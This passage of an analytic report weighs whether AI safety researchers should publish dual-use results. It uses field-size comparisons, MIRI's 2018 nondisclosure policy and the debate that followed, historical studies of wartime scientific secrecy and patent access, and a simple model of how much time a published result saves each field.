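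The safety field could afford this too, since the cost of less than $1 million is about a two-thousandth of what the listed philanthropists expect to give in 2026. The field's main shortage is people, so agents that replace labour might help it proportionally more than they help the laboratories. As agents do more of the work, the fields' relative budgets would matter more and their relative headcounts less. Anthropic's budget alone is more than six times the safety field's.

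The laboratories may still benefit more, because a company can use its newest model internally before selling access to it, and can give its agents private code and records of failed experiments. Agents also do best when a computer can check their work. It is fairly easy to measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but researchers often disagree about whether it makes a model more honest. The difference should be smaller for safety problems with a clear score, such as resisting a known set of attacks.

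### Limits on what a large field can take in

Researchers in a large field have a lot to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see how citation patterns changed as the number of papers published in a field each year grew. In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. A new paper was less likely ever to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

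Their explanation is that people with too much to read fall back on work that everyone already knows. New ideas also compete for attention, so none gets enough to build a following. If this holds for AI, most safety papers will have little effect on the capabilities field, however many people could read them, but the few that gain a following may reach almost everyone. A safety author then has less to worry about from the average paper than from the small chance of writing one that the whole field adopts.

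Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a field uses an idea, because an engineer can use a method in a product without citing it. The study also compared fields of different sizes but could not change the size of any field. Researchers don't try to follow all of machine learning, either. Someone who works on robustness reads mainly about robustness, where a new paper competes with far fewer others. Agents that search the literature might ease the shortage of attention, but they would worsen it if they also wrote more papers.

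Computing power also limits how much a larger field can gain from a published idea. If a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a year and its staff already have 1,000 ideas waiting, an outside idea gets a large test only if it looks better than one of the 100 the laboratory would otherwise have tested. Even then, the laboratory gains only the difference in value between the two. Agents don't remove this limit, and they could lengthen the queue by proposing more ideas.

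A shortage of computing power reduces what a laboratory gains from one more published idea, especially an idea about something its staff already work on. The laboratory is more likely to test an idea early if it is of a kind that nobody there had considered. The shortage can affect safety researchers outside the laboratories even more, because they may be unable to run a single experiment as large as a laboratory's.

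## What does a small field lose when its results are withheld?

A safety researcher who withholds a result from capabilities researchers usually keeps it from most other safety researchers as well. People who favour publishing think this hurts the safety field badly, because a single result makes up a much larger share of the usable inputs in a small field. Two teams may run the same experiment, or a student may never hear of the field, though the latter is hard to trace to any one author's decision to withhold a result.

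### Missing results and repeated work

Suppose researchers find a way to detect when a language model is concealing something, and tell nobody. Anyone else who needs the method has to do without it, find a substitute or discover it again. If the discovery took two people six months, repeating it would take another person-year. That is about 0.17% of the yearly work of 600 technical safety researchers, but only 0.01 to 0.02% of the yearly work of 5,000 to 10,000 frontier capabilities researchers.

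Repeating work can be useful, because a second team that independently reaches the same answer has checked it. But two secretive teams never compare their answers, so they do the work of a check without learning whether they agree. They will probably repeat each other's failures too, since a researcher who withholds a project also withholds its dead ends. If only ten people work on a problem, one person's wasted year is a tenth of that year's work on it.

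### How the losses compound

A new result often needs several earlier ones, so withholding a modest share of results can hold up a lot of later work. Suppose that authors withhold a fifth of the field's results at random, and that a new result needs five earlier ones. The chance that all five are public is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the withholding would block or delay about 67% of the work that could have followed.

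The table gives the chance that everything a new result needs is public:

| Share of results withheld | Needs 1 earlier result | Needs 2 | Needs 5 | Needs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies when each result needs only the one before it. If five successive researchers each have a 20% chance of withholding their step, the work reaches a sixth 33% of the time. If Leake is right that alignment research is largely sequential, withholding can interrupt it especially easily.

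A missing result rarely ends a project, though. When a project needs five results and authors withhold a fifth of all results, one is missing on average. If rediscovering each missing result takes three months, projects finish three months late on average, which is much less serious than a 67% chance of failure. Researchers can also see their own group's unpublished work. If two of the five results come from their own group, the chance of having all five rises from 33% to 51%.

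The calculation is also too optimistic because authors withhold the results they think are most powerful, rather than a random sample. Other researchers are likely to need those results most often. Someone who doesn't know that a result exists may not realise what is missing, and so may abandon a project that was three months from working.

### Criticism, recruits and reputation

Authors who withhold their work also lose readers who could find its mistakes. Suppose an argument contains an error and each reader has a 5% chance of noticing it. Three trusted colleagues will catch it about 14% of the time, while 100 readers will almost certainly catch it. Real readers tend to miss the same things, so the true difference is probably smaller. But an undetected error in safety work can be dangerous, since a developer may rely on a method that doesn't work.

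Papers also bring people into a field. An academic at the University of Melbourne, writing in the 2023 debate about interpretability research, expected colleagues to take up alignment or interpretability if they found it interesting or good for their status. They are unlikely to find it either if they can't read the best work or publish their own. Most academics need publications to get jobs and grants, so a norm against publishing excludes many of them, even if they care about safety.

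Even a slight fall in recruitment compounds over time. The technical safety field recently doubled in size, growing 26% a year. Five more years at that rate would take it from 600 people to about 1,900, compared with about 1,500 at 20% a year. Nobody knows whether withholding results would slow growth by that much. Some of the people a good safety paper attracts will also go on to make AI systems more capable, which is one reason Payor wanted to recruit by invitation.

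A donor who can't read a group's results has to trust its staff or pay someone with permission to read them. This is easier with an established group than with a newcomer, so secrecy may favour people donors already know.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In a 2018 post about its new research directions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a policy of making most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), a LessWrong essay that quotes the policy, attributes it to concern about advancing AI capabilities and concern that very powerful AI might arrive soon. Leake later urged everyone to put the burden of proof on publication,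 as MIRI had done.

The caution extended to private conversations with other alignment researchers. The essay also quotes someone involved in MIRI's research who later concluded, "I think we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). According to this person, the thinking was that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had a mindset useful for both alignment and capabilities. If MIRI's researchers discussed their work with outsiders, that mindset might spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. The person thought MIRI hadn't had enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

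This reasoning made the harm depend on more steps than the benefit did. The mindset could do good if it spread to other alignment researchers and proved useful to them, but to do harm it had to spread to them, reach OpenAI and prove useful there. If each step had a 50% chance, the benefit would have had a 25% chance and the harm 12.5%. Secrecy could still have been right if the harm would have been more than twice as bad as the benefit was good, but someone would have had to argue that it was.

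The remark is one person's judgment, and outsiders can't easily check it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who replied to the essay, pointed out that other people at MIRI presumably disagreed, or it wouldn't have had the policy. He couldn't tell who was right because he didn't know the secrets, so the secrecy itself made the policy harder to evaluate. He also doubted that everything MIRI withheld counted as alignment research, though he presumed it had some bearing on alignment.

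Withholding results may also have reduced MIRI's influence. Another respondent thought that MIRI no longer led the discussion of AI safety despite its early start, and attributed this partly to its lack of significant AI publications since the mid-2010s. This is weak evidence against the 2018 policy, because the shortage began before the policy did and MIRI could have lost influence for other reasons.

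A more sympathetic commenter suspected that MIRI had put research ahead of communication while it was optimistic about its research directions. The commenter called this a reasonable bet and was glad that MIRI had recently been publishing much more. A few years of silence might have mattered little if the research had succeeded, but if it failed, other researchers would have had neither a solution nor a record of what MIRI had tried.

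### The 2023 argument about withdrawal

The essay criticised MIRI among others. Its author thought that many people worried about AI risk had come to treat slower AI progress as an end in itself, and called their behaviour "individual withdrawal", including refusing to work on capabilities, avoiding jobs connected with AI and declining to publish alignment research. Unlike a government ban, which would bind everyone in a country, individual withdrawal affects only people who already care about the risk.

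The author expected withholding to separate alignment researchers further from the people who build the most advanced systems. The author also expected alignment research to get worse, because researchers would stop talking freely and would avoid subjects that might advance capabilities. Those subjects may be the most promising ones, since anyone who learns how to build an aligned general intelligence must also learn how to build a general intelligence. Avoiding them seems the most important loss the essay describes, because researchers can release a withheld result later, but they will have nothing to release if they never do the research.

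The essay is much weaker on what withdrawal achieves. Its author calls the slowdown minor without estimating it, and asks readers to decide whether the time gained justifies the loss. In a reply to Byrnes, the author even suggested that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines. Byrnes objected that some actions speed up AI a great deal for very little benefit to safety, and that people who ignore timelines won't notice which ones. He was right about this, since the claim that withdrawal isn't worth the loss already depends on some view of how much time it gains.

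Byrnes accepted that most of the costs were real, but wanted researchers to judge each case separately. He called it a clear win to keep quiet about ideas that he thinks people will inevitably discover on the way to building general AI. He perhaps goes on developing such ideas privately, and discusses them freely only after someone else has published them.

The benefit of withholding is less clear than Byrnes suggests. If he withholds an idea in 2027 and someone else publishes it in 2030, both alignment and capabilities researchers lose three years in which they could have built on it. Withholding is better only if those three years would have helped capabilities research more than alignment research. Byrnes can reduce the loss by developing the idea himself, but he can't do as much alone as the whole field could. He admitted that he finds these decisions stressful and never knows whether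 he has made the right ones.

Another commenter defended caution by arguing that, even if the theorists who urge it are wrong, following their advice would slow capabilities research more than practical alignment research. That might be true when skilled people leave capabilities work, but it is doubtful for most withheld safety papers, because capabilities researchers have so much else to draw on. Withholding a paper would slow them more than it slows safety researchers only if the paper contained an unusually useful improvement.

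A commenter who is an engineer argued that once someone solves alignment, every frontier laboratory has to adopt the solution, and someone has to stop others from building an equally powerful unaligned system. The engineer doubted that a small group that talked to nobody could solve alignment, and was certain that it couldn't do the rest. A safety method protects people only once developers use it, so researchers who withhold one from the laboratories will eventually have to share it with them.

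### Tools improve when many people use them

The writer 1a3orn made a related point about interpretability, arguing that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they think of interpretability as a theoretical subject. If one brilliant insight will solve it, secrecy might not do great harm, because a closed group could find that insight. But if interpretability also needs good software, secrecy does much more harm, because software improves through use. PyTorch, a popular program for building neural networks, got better because thousands of people complained about it, fixed small faults and rewrote parts of it.

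A small field that keeps a tool to itself loses the free labour of everyone outside it, including capabilities researchers. Small improvements multiply, so if each group that uses a tool makes it 1% better each year, 100 groups will make it about 2.7 times as good in a year, while ten groups will make it about 1.1 times as good. Real tools won't improve so smoothly, because not every improvement adds to the others.

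1a3orn thought good interpretability tools would probably speed up capabilities too, but would still rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier in a world where everyone can and does look inside their models than six months later in a world without the tools. A commenter replied that people could build a powerful AI system from parts they understood and still not understand the whole. If so, wide use would improve the tools without making the most dangerous systems much safer.

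### What happened when other sciences lost access

The First World War cut many scientists off from research they had relied on. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this to measure how much scientists lose when they can't see other people's work. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its allies largely stopped exchanging journals and attending the same conferences. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500.

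Citations of recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations of the enemy's pre-war research didn't fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the newer papers, rather than that they refused to cite their enemies for political reasons.

Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing those in subjects that had depended on the enemy's best research with those in subjects that had depended on research from home. For example, 32% of American biochemists' citations of leading research had been to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. The comparison controls for disruption that affected all scientists equally, and the overall result held when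 Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did the most weapons work.

The quality of the missing research mattered a great deal. The fall in output was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost far more papers than the others did. If safety researchers withhold their most important results, the damage could be much greater than one would expect from the number of missing papers.

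For years, the war cut scientists off from whole countries that led the world in their subjects. The safety field is unlikely to impose anything nearly as severe on itself. If a safety researcher withholds one paper in five, everyone can still read the other four, and the researcher can still mention the fifth to a colleague. The study is therefore better evidence that access to the best work matters than of how much the safety field would lose.

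Secrecy about inventions in the Second World War is a closer parallel, because it hid particular work. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered kept secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders together at the end of November 1945, so inventions from 1940 had usually been secret for much longer than those from 1945. Gross compared how often later patents cited the earlier and more recent inventions.

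Among all the patents, Gross found no clear effect of longer secrecy on the chance of ever being cited. An effect appeared only among firms that weren't doing research for the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer, after allowing for differences between subjects and years. The longer-held secrets mainly received fewer citations from patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterwards, and this gap later faded. Gross took this to mean that a generation of follow-up work was missing, but that inventors hadn't forgotten the ideas for good.

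Firms on government contracts could ask for permission to share their secret inventions with suppliers, which may help explain why their patents showed no such effect. If so, the loss depends heavily on who still has access to the secret work.

Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms that received many orders became less likely to seek patents in the same areas after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among firms with few earlier patents and no government contract. Firms that specialised in one technology were more likely to stop patenting altogether. Small safety groups are in a similar position if they work on one subject and have no funder who can see their private results.

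The comparison isn't exact, because the orders delayed firms' patent rights as well as hiding their ideas. A firm that couldn't sell an invention had a good financial reason to change direction. But safety researchers who can't publish also lose much of their usual reward, since publications help them get jobs, grants and credit, so they too might move to subjects where they can publish.

Gross also found evidence that secrecy worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only in 1945, as the secrecy ended. In the study, withholding held back follow-up work at some firms but also kept sensitive technology out of public view. Its effect on American invention as a whole is uncertain. The areas with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

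Making knowledge easier to find seems to increase invention. Before the Internet, Americans could read patents at a network of libraries, which the patent office expanded into every state between 1975 and 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compares areas around the new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries that held other government documents. Within 15 miles of a new patent library, local inventors' patents rose by 8 to 20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%.

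The rise came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere, as would be expected if inventors were picking up ideas from other places. It was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to contain the most useful technical detail. Libraries had to apply to join the network, so some may have applied just as local invention was about to increase. But the areas had similar patenting rates beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely.

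In their 2018 working paper, Furman and colleagues reported that the boost from new patent libraries disappeared once the Internet arrived. Inventors everywhere could then find the same patents online, so the finding doesn't show that access stopped mattering. A withheld safety result isn't online, so the Internet doesn't reduce the loss from withholding it. The bigger difference is scale. A new patent library gave inventors access to a huge collection of other people's work, while withholding one safety paper removes a tiny part of what safety researchers can read.

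### Own output and all inputs

The main weakness of the case for publishing is that it can exaggerate how much safety researchers depend on one another's work. If the field withheld a fifth of its own results, its members would still have PyTorch, public language models and thousands of papers from the rest of machine learning, so they would lose less than a fifth of their inputs.

The share of useful work a small field loses when one paper is withheld depends heavily on which papers are counted. The conference dataset described above had 150 papers from 2026 with links to the safety field, and about 70 times as many without. One withheld paper would be about 0.7% of the 150, but only about 0.01% of all the papers. The first figure is too high because safety researchers also read other work, and the second is too low because most machine-learning papers are no use to them.

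A better estimate multiplies the share of results a field withholds by the share of its inputs that normally come from its own results. If safety researchers get 40% of their useful inputs from one another and withhold a fifth of their results, they lose 8% of their inputs, not 20%. The compounding effect also shrinks. If a new result needs five earlier ones, two would come from the safety field, and the chance that both are public is 64%. Withholding would then block or delay 36% of new results instead of 67%.

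Reference lists are one way to estimate how much safety papers rely on other safety papers. Iaria and colleagues used pre-war citations in this way to work out how much each group of scientists relied on research from home and abroad. The method would miss some of the mainstream contribution, because researchers don't always cite the software and models they use. Reliance on other safety papers probably also varies by subject, since someone who studies the theory of goal-directed systems has fewer mainstream papers to use than someone who studies robustness.

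But inputs can't always replace one another. A researcher who needs to know whether a model is deceiving its developers can't make up for a missing method with better general-purpose software. Most of the leading research that American biochemists cited before the war came from their own side, yet their output still fell by about a third relative to that of biologists. The two groups' dependence on enemy research had differed by only 26 percentage points. If the loss scales down in proportion, removing 8% of the safety field's inputs would reduce its output by about 10%. This estimate is very rough because it applies one historical comparison to a different kind of field, but it suggests that losing even a small share of inputs can matter.

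Safety and capabilities researchers both use other inputs besides safety results, so a comparison should account for the share of each field's inputs that safety results supply. If they supply 40% of the safety field's inputs and 1% of the capabilities field's, the average result is 40 times as important to the safety field, relative to everything else each field uses. If the safety field's share is only 10%, the average result is ten times as important. These figures are invented, but input shares are a better basis for comparison than headcounts, because a safety researcher who mostly uses mainstream work loses much less when a colleague withholds a result.

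## What does a simple model say about which effect is larger?

A simple model can estimate whether publishing a dual-use result widens the safety margin. The model here is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative unless sourced. It assumes that each field has a fixed amount of work left and works at a steady speed.

### One-off results

A one-off result supplies a fixed piece of needed work and does not change the speed of later work. A dataset that someone would otherwise have had to collect is an example. The time saved is the work the result spares a field, divided by the work the field does in a year:

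time saved = (a × v) / s

- v is what the result would be worth to the field if everyone made full use of it, in units of work.
- a is the share of that value the field absorbs, between 0 and 1.
- s is the field's speed, in units of work a year.

Publishing widens the safety margin when this quotient is larger for safety than for capabilities. Suppose that the capabilities field works 100 times as fast as the safety field and makes full use of a result, while safety researchers make use of only half of it:

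| | Safety field | Capabilities field |
|---|---|---|
| Value if fully absorbed | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Share absorbed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed | 1,000 units a year | 100,000 units a year |
| Time saved | about 4.4 hours | about 5.3 minutes |

The capabilities field gets twice as much out of the result, but the safety field saves 50 times as much time. Publication would leave the margin unchanged only if the result were worth 50 times as much to capabilities as to safety.

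Neither field works at a steady speed. Sparing a growing field one unit of work today means it has one unit less to do at the end, so the time saved depends on how fast it is working by then. If the safety field grows by 26% a year for five years and the capabilities field by 35%, and their speeds grow at the same rates, the safety field will be working 3.2 times as fast as now and the capabilities field 4.5 times as fast. Both then save less time than they would at a steady speed, but the capabilities field's saving shrinks more, so the break-even value rises from 50 to about 70.

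AI progress can also speed itself up, because researchers use today's models to build the next ones. A capabilities result then brings forward some of the later acceleration too, which offsets part of this shrinkage. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate very roughly that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, makes AI research about 9% more productive. They calculate that this figure would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, and they think it has been rising.

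*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) proposes a related test, which compares the research still needed to build a friendly AI, the paper's term for an aligned one, with the research still needed to build general AI of any kind. If friendly AI needs 2,000 more units and general AI needs 200, a project passes only if it produces at least ten units of friendly AI research for each unit of general AI research.

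Gooen and Shovelain's test gives the same answer as the safety margin when both fields are on course to finish together, but it is stricter when safety is behind. Suppose safety has 8,000 units of work left, which will take eight years, and capabilities has 500,000, which will take five. The test requires at least 1.6 units of safety work for every 100 units of capabilities work, while the margin improves with anything more than 1 unit per 100. A result worth 1.2 units to safety and 100 to capabilities brings safety forward by about 10.5 hours and capabilities by about 8.8, so publishing it helps slightly. It fails the stricter test because a world that produced only results like it would reach dangerous capabilities before finishing the safety work. The test is therefore better suited to planning all of the world's research than to deciding whether to publish one result while other research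 continues.

Both approaches weigh the amount of benefit against the amount of harm instead of sorting research into safe and dangerous. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* criticizes RLHF on the same basis, arguing that it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

### General speed-ups

A general speed-up, which might come from better software for running experiments, makes all later work in a field faster by some percentage. The time this saves doesn't depend on the size of the field. If everyone works 1% faster, a field of 100,000 people produces 100 times as much extra work as a field of 1,000, but it also needs 100 times as much extra work to save a day. For a small speed-up, the time saved is roughly the percentage multiplied by the years of work left.

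Suppose again that safety has eight years of work left and capabilities five. A tool that speeds up safety by 0.1% and capabilities by 0.2% saves about 2.9 days of safety work and 3.6 days of capabilities work, so publishing it narrows the margin. Safety has more work left, but this doesn't make up for the smaller percentage. The tool would have to speed up safety by 0.125% to break even.

The hypothetical interpretability tool from the first section gives the opposite answer. It saves the safety field 1%, or about 29 days, and the capabilities field 0.02%, or about nine hours. But the follow-up trick that saved the capabilities field 2% would bring dangerous capabilities about 36 days closer. A hundredfold difference in size protects the margin much better from a one-off result than from a general speed-up.

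The calculation may also overstate the benefit to safety. With these numbers, adequate safety methods would arrive three years after dangerous capabilities, so some of the 2.9 days saved by the tool would come after the danger had begun. Someone who thinks that safety work done after that point comes too late should count only the first five years, in which the safety field would gain about 1.8 days. On that view, the tool would have to speed up safety by as large a percentage as capabilities for publication to break even.

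### Opening results

A result that opens a new line of research is valuable mainly for the follow-up work it makes possible. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner compares research to a game in which each technology unlocks others. He worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that helps unlock entirely new capabilities.

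A larger field may do more follow-up work, so the value it absorbs can grow with its size. Let N be the number of researchers in a field. If absorbed value grows as N to the power b, and speed grows as N to the power k, then:

time saved grows as N^(b − k)

An exponent k of 0 means size makes no difference, and a k of 1 means doubling the field doubles the quantity. At 0.75, doubling the field raises the quantity by about 68%. The next table uses a k of 0.75 and compares two fields, one 100 times as large as the other, which makes the larger field about 32 times as fast.

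| b | Value absorbed by the larger field, relative to the smaller | Which field saves more time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | the smaller, 32 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 32 times as much | neither |
| 1 | 100 times as much | the larger, 3.2 to 1 |

If the larger field is only ten times the size of the smaller one, the smaller field's advantage at b = 0 falls to 5.6 to 1, and the larger field's advantage at b = 1 falls to 1.8 to 1. If it is a thousand times the size, the advantages are 178 to 1 and 5.6 to 1.

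In Cohen and Levinthal's equation, a group that does more research absorbs a larger share of outside knowledge, which is one reason for b to be above zero. But that share can't exceed 100%. In the one-off example, a hundredfold increase in size doubled the share absorbed, which corresponds to a b of only about 0.15.

For opening results, a natural first assumption is that b equals k. Follow-up work is research too, so people doing it will get in one another's way about as much as researchers usually do. A field that is 32 times as fast at research in general would then also be 32 times as fast at following up the result, and publication would move both dates equally.

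Something else, such as computing power, has to favour one field to break this tie. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the transformer gives large gains when developers train models with a lot of computing power, but relatively small gains when they use little. If a safety paper contained an improvement of this kind, a rich laboratory would gain more from it than we would expect from its number of researchers, and b could be well above k. But if the laboratory already had many promising ideas waiting to be tested, it might hardly follow up the paper, and b could be below k.

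### How much faster is a larger field?

Both b and k are uncertain, but economists have at least tried to measure k. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review methods for estimating an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is the level of technology.
- I is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant.
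- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.
- λ measures how much progress rises when more people do research at the same time. This is k.

λ and β are easy to confuse because both can make extra researchers look unproductive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy halved about every 13 years between 1930 and 2015. Their main equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers at any one time doubles the rate of progress, so it attributes the whole decline to ideas becoming harder to find. We therefore can't use the decline to tell whether k is 1 or much lower.

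Many papers about AI report the ratio λ/β instead, because it determines whether growing research effort can sustain progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that their version of this ratio is about 1 for AI research, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. A ratio of 1 could mean that k and β are both 0.75 or that both are 0.2, and these would have very different consequences here.

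The value of 0.75 is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it too, and attributes it to Bloom and colleagues. Measured values are usually lower. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. The earlier estimates in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) run from 0.10 to 0.85, but most are below 0.5. For software research, *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another.

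A lower k greatly weakens the small field's advantage. The first column of results below is for a finding whose absorbed value doesn't depend on field size, and the last is for one whose absorbed value rises in proportion to field size. The larger field again has 100 times as many researchers.

| k | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | smaller field, 2.5 to 1 | larger field, 4 to 1 | larger field, 40 to 1 |
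| 0.4 | smaller field, 6.3 to 1 | larger field, 1.6 to 1 | larger field, 16 to 1 |
| 0.75 | smaller field, 32 to 1 | smaller field, 3.2 to 1 | larger field, 3.2 to 1 |
| 1 | smaller field, 100 to 1 | smaller field, 10 to 1 | neither |

In the one-off example, the capabilities field works 100 times as fast as the safety field. If that is because it has 100 times as many people, then k is 1. With a k of 0.75, publishing would break even when the result was worth only 16 times as much to capabilities as to safety. With a k of 0.2, that figure falls to 1.3, which makes the case for publishing much weaker.

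A λ of 0.2 may be too low for this comparison. Erdil and colleagues warn that a poor measure of research effort can make λ look very small. For example, if a change in patent law produces more patents without any more research, progress will seem not to respond to research effort. They also found that in many practical cases no measure of effort significantly improves on the assumption that effort makes no difference, a result that reflects the limits of the data more than the nature of research. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour, which is closer to what N means here.

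The two fields also work largely on different problems. A hundred people spread over ten problems will repeat one another's work less often than a hundred people who all try to detect deception in the same way. The capabilities field covers a huge range of subjects, so its speed may have kept up with its size better than the average study suggests. A k between 0.4 and 0.75 seems a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out a value well outside that range.

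A single exponent may also be wrong for a very large field. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than this limit has, but that this could change when AI systems do the research. Many copies of one model also tend to think alike. He says that almost nobody has studied the limit, and suggests measuring how fast larger and larger groups of AI agents improve the training of a small language model.

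*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a small experiment of this general kind. Three automated laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone, but they sometimes ran much the same experiments before seeing each other's results. The three cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. This is consistent with a k below 1, but three laboratories are far too few to estimate k.

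If the capabilities field is near such a limit, it works more slowly than its size suggests, so a published result saves it more time for each unit of work it no longer has to do. The same limit would restrict how much follow-up work the field could do on an opening result, so it would lower b as well as k.

### Rediscovery and the relevant crowd

So far the model has assumed that nobody else would ever find a withheld result, but usually somebody would. Steiner expects hoarded secrets to lose their value quickly. Similarly, publishing a general speed-up helps a field only until the field would have had it anyway.

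Whether to publish can depend as much on what the likely rediscoverers would do with a result as on how soon they would find it. Suppose that in two years a laboratory would independently discover the tool that speeds up safety by 0.1% and capabilities by 0.2%. If the laboratory would then publish it, publishing now would give both fields two extra years of use, worth 0.7 days to safety and 1.5 days to capabilities, so the author should still withhold it. But if the laboratory would share it only within the capabilities field, safety researchers would never get it unless the author published. Publishing would then gain safety the full 2.9 days and capabilities only 1.5, so the author should publish.

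Rediscovery makes less difference to the loss from withholding a one-off result. Whoever rediscovers it has to do the work that publication would have spared them, so the loss remains unless they had already done most of that work.

The number of people working on the relevant problem also matters. Dividing by the speed of the whole capabilities field assumes that any work in the field brings dangerous capabilities closer. But if a single unsolved problem is delaying those capabilities, only work on that problem changes when they arrive. A result can save a lot of time on a problem that few people work on, such as one kind of robustness, which Steiner guessed had about ten people working on it.

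Suppose that the capabilities field does 100,000 units of work a year but only 100 on the problem that is holding it up. A result worth one unit on that problem would bring dangerous capabilities forward by about 3.7 days instead of 5.3 minutes. If the result still saved safety 4.4 hours, publishing would favour capabilities by 20 to 1, even though the result and the size of both fields had not changed. Likewise, if the main unsolved safety problem gets only ten units of work a year, a result worth half a unit on it saves 18 days.

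Cunningham and colleagues describe how one part of AI development can hold back the rest. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that each cost $50. If researchers halve the cost of one, the total falls from $100 to $75. Halving it again saves only $12.50 more, and further work on it can never bring the total below $50. Once one process is much cheaper than the other, even a large improvement to it may barely advance capabilities, and a modest improvement to the more expensive process may matter much more.

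### Safety work that needs calendar time

Extra people can't do much to speed up the sequential work that Leake emphasises, or a year-long test of how a system behaves. One commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's model made a related point, that it neglected serial advances and so didn't account for each additional researcher in a given year contributing less than the last.

Now suppose that safety needs both eight years of ordinary work and a chain of steps that takes nine years. The two can go on at the same time, so adequate methods will be ready in nine years. The result in the one-off example would shorten the ordinary work by 4.4 hours, but the methods would not be ready any sooner because the chain would still take nine years. Capabilities would still arrive 5.3 minutes sooner. Publishing would therefore narrow the margin, even though safety researchers saved 50 times as much working time.

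Nobody knows whether a chain like this will decide when safety methods are ready. If the author gives it a 50% chance, the expected saving for safety falls from 4.4 hours to 2.2, which is still far more than 5.3 minutes. To justify withholding the result, the author would have to be about 98% sure that the chain won't decide the timing. For a result worth 20 times as much to capabilities as to safety, 60% would be enough. Leake's argument is therefore strongest for results that already favour capabilities somewhat, and fairly weak for ordinary one-off results.

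Sequential work can also be a strong reason to publish. If the result is a step that later work depends on and would take someone else six months to repeat, publishing it could bring adequate safety methods forward by six months. Capabilities research also has steps that nobody can speed up. Trammell notes that training runs include computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and that more computing power doesn't shorten that wait. If new capabilities had to wait for the next large training run, an idea published too late for that run might not change when they arrive.

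### When a few results carry most of the value

Averages can be misleading if progress comes in jumps. Erdil and colleagues charted the efficiency of Stockfish, a chess program, from 2013 to 2024 and found a jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. If safety research sometimes leads to jumps this large in AI capabilities, one result could outweigh everything else the field publishes.

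Suppose safety researchers have 100 results to publish. Ninety-nine are like the one-off example, and the last is an opening result that would save safety researchers 20 days and capabilities researchers 60.

| Decision | Safety gains | Capabilities gains | Change in the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all 100 | 38 days | 60 days | 22 days worse |
| Withhold only the opening result | 18 days | 0.4 days | 18 days better |
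| Withhold ten suspicious results, including the opening result | 16 days | 0.3 days | 16 days better |
| Withhold all 100 | 0 | 0 | none |

In this example, mistakenly withholding nine harmless results shrinks the margin by less than two days, while publishing the dangerous one shrinks it by 40. If nobody can tell which result is dangerous, withholding everything is better than publishing everything. But the numbers could just as easily be reversed. If the opening result saved safety 60 days and capabilities 20, publishing all 100 results would improve the margin by about 58 days, and withholding the most impressive one would lose most of that gain.

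So a lot depends on whether authors can recognise an opening result and tell which field it favours. This is especially hard when a method works best at large scale. A safety researcher who can afford to test an idea only on a small model may see a slight improvement, publish it as a minor finding, and learn years later that the idea greatly improves large models.

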